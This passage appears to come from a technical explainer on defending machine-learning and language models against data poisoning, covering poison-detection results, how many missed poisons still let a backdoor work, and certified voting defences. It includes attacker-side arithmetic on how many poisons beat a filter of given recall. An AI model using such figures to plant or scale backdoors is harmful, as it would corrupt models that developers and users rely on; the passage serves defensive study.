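| BadCLIP++ | 88.7% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 81.2% | 91.7% | 1.6% |

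On the first three attacks, TraceGuard did about as well as a perfect filter. Deleting the same number of examples at random left BadCLIP++ at 88.8%, so the benefit came from choosing the right examples.

On ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard found 91% of the poisons, but the attack still succeeded because the missed 9% were enough to sustain it. Deleting only the poisons it had found, and keeping all the clean data, left the success rate at 79.0%, compared with 81.2% when nothing was removed and 1.6% with a perfect filter. TraceGuard's false positives therefore weren't the main reason the attack survived. These figures come from a single training run, but the gap between 79.0% and 1.6% is too large to be noise.

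*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, from October 2026, compares the accuracy of detectors' poison rankings with the safety of the retrained models. The attack changes 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels and leaves the images unchanged. The detectors look for labels that don't fit the image and don't measure influence.

In tests on a backdoor that makes the model mistake dogs for cats, each detector deleted 2,728 images. One detector had a 95.9% chance of ranking a random poisoned image above a random clean one, and the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after its deletions. Another had a slightly lower chance, 95.1%, but the attack succeeded only 25.7% of the time after its deletions. A model trained on correct labels classifies 6.1% of dog images with the trigger as cats.

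The first measure averages over the whole ranking, while the deletions cover only about the top 5%. AUPRC gives more weight to the top and put these two detectors in the right order, at 0.35 and 0.73. But of two similar nearest-neighbour scores, the one with the higher AUPRC left a slightly higher attack success rate on both class pairs in this comparison, so AUPRC isn't a perfect guide either.

The paper also found that catching more poisons does not always reduce attack success further. When the attacker designed the label changes to evade one of the detectors, that detector caught 28% of them and another caught 45%. After retraining, the attack success rates differed by only about two percentage points, which is within the noise. The paper interprets this as a limit on what deletion can achieve, but it is also possible that neither detector caught enough, since both left more than half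 of the changed labels in place.

### How many poisons can a defender miss?

Suppose an attacker plants 500 poisons among ten million documents, and the defender's filter has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The filter removes 450 poisons and about 10,000 clean documents, so only about 4% of the flagged documents are poisons. Losing 0.1% of the clean data does little harm. The more important question is whether the remaining 50 poisons can still create a backdoor.

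Whether removing the flagged examples removes the backdoor depends on how many poisoned examples the attack needs. In Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments, 250 worked and 100 didn't, so 50 would probably fail. But in Hammoudeh and Lowd's text attack, 50 were enough to make a fine-tuned model misclassify one film review.

Adding clean documents would hardly weaken the remaining 50 poisoned ones, because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. The filter therefore has to miss fewer than a fixed number of them, however large the dataset is.

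The attacker can respond by planting more poisons. If an attack works only when *m* poisons remain after a filter with recall *r*, the attacker has to plant about *m*/(1 − *r*). When *m* is 250, the attacker has to plant about 1,560 at the 84% recall that TracIn reached in the Qwen3-8B test, 2,500 at 90%, and 25,000 at 99%. This assumes that recall stays the same as the attacker adds poisons, but extra poisons may mask one another or make their shared pattern easier to notice.

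An imperfect filter can still make an attack much harder. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimated that getting 250 comments into a training set would mean posting on 100,000 to 1 million web pages. A filter with 90% recall would raise that to between 1 million and 10 million pages. The filter would be less of an obstacle to someone who supplies a dataset directly, because extra poisoned examples are easy to write.

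### A guarantee without detection

Some defences leave the poisons in the data and limit the damage they can do. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one part, based only on the example itself, so an inserted poison can change at most one model's vote.

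Suppose 101 models vote on a photograph of a stop sign, with 80 voting for "stop" and 21 for "speed limit". If an attacker inserts 29 poisons and each one changes a different model's vote, "stop" still wins by 51 to 50. A thirtieth poison could reverse the result. With two possible answers and an odd number of models *T*, of which *V* vote for the winner, the result survives

*V* − (*T* + 1)/2

inserted poisons. Here that is 80 − 51 = 29. The guarantee holds whatever the poisons look like, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

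*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) derives this formula from the median. If a vote for "stop" counts as 0 and a vote for "speed limit" as 1, the median of the 101 votes is the majority's answer. The median stays at 0 as long as at least 51 votes do, so its breakdown point is about 50%.

That 50% is a share of the models, not of the training examples. In the worst case, 51 poisoned examples, each in a different part of the dataset, could overturn even a unanimous vote of 101 models. In a dataset of ten million examples, 51 is only 0.0005%. So 101 models are far too few to guarantee resistance to an attack with 250 poisons. That would take at least 501 models in complete agreement, or about 835 if 80% of them agree.

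With 501 models, each would train on only 0.2% of the data, which can greatly reduce accuracy. Levine and Feizi could guarantee predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10. By the formula, withstanding 500 insertions takes about 1,000 models, so each would train on only about 60 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. That can be enough to learn handwritten digits, but the photographs in CIFAR-10 are harder to learn.

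Hammoudeh and Lowd note in their earlier comparison that defences with guarantees can cause up to ten times as many errors on clean data. A network can normally learn a rare case from one or two examples, and limiting each example's influence prevents this. The developer must also run every model to produce a single answer.

The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes one poisoned example is enough to control a model. If each model needed 250, as in the gibberish experiments, overturning a unanimous vote of 101 models would take 51 × 250, or 12,750 poisoned examples. Voting might then stop attacks far larger than the guarantee covers. But a developer can't count on this, because some attacks need very few poisoned examples and a model trained on less data may be easier to poison.

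Developers can also filter the data first and then train the models that vote. In the example with ten million documents, the filter left 50 of the 500 poisoned documents, which is the most that a unanimous vote of 101 models is guaranteed to withstand. Protection against all 500 would then depend on the filter's recall, which the voting scheme doesn't guarantee.
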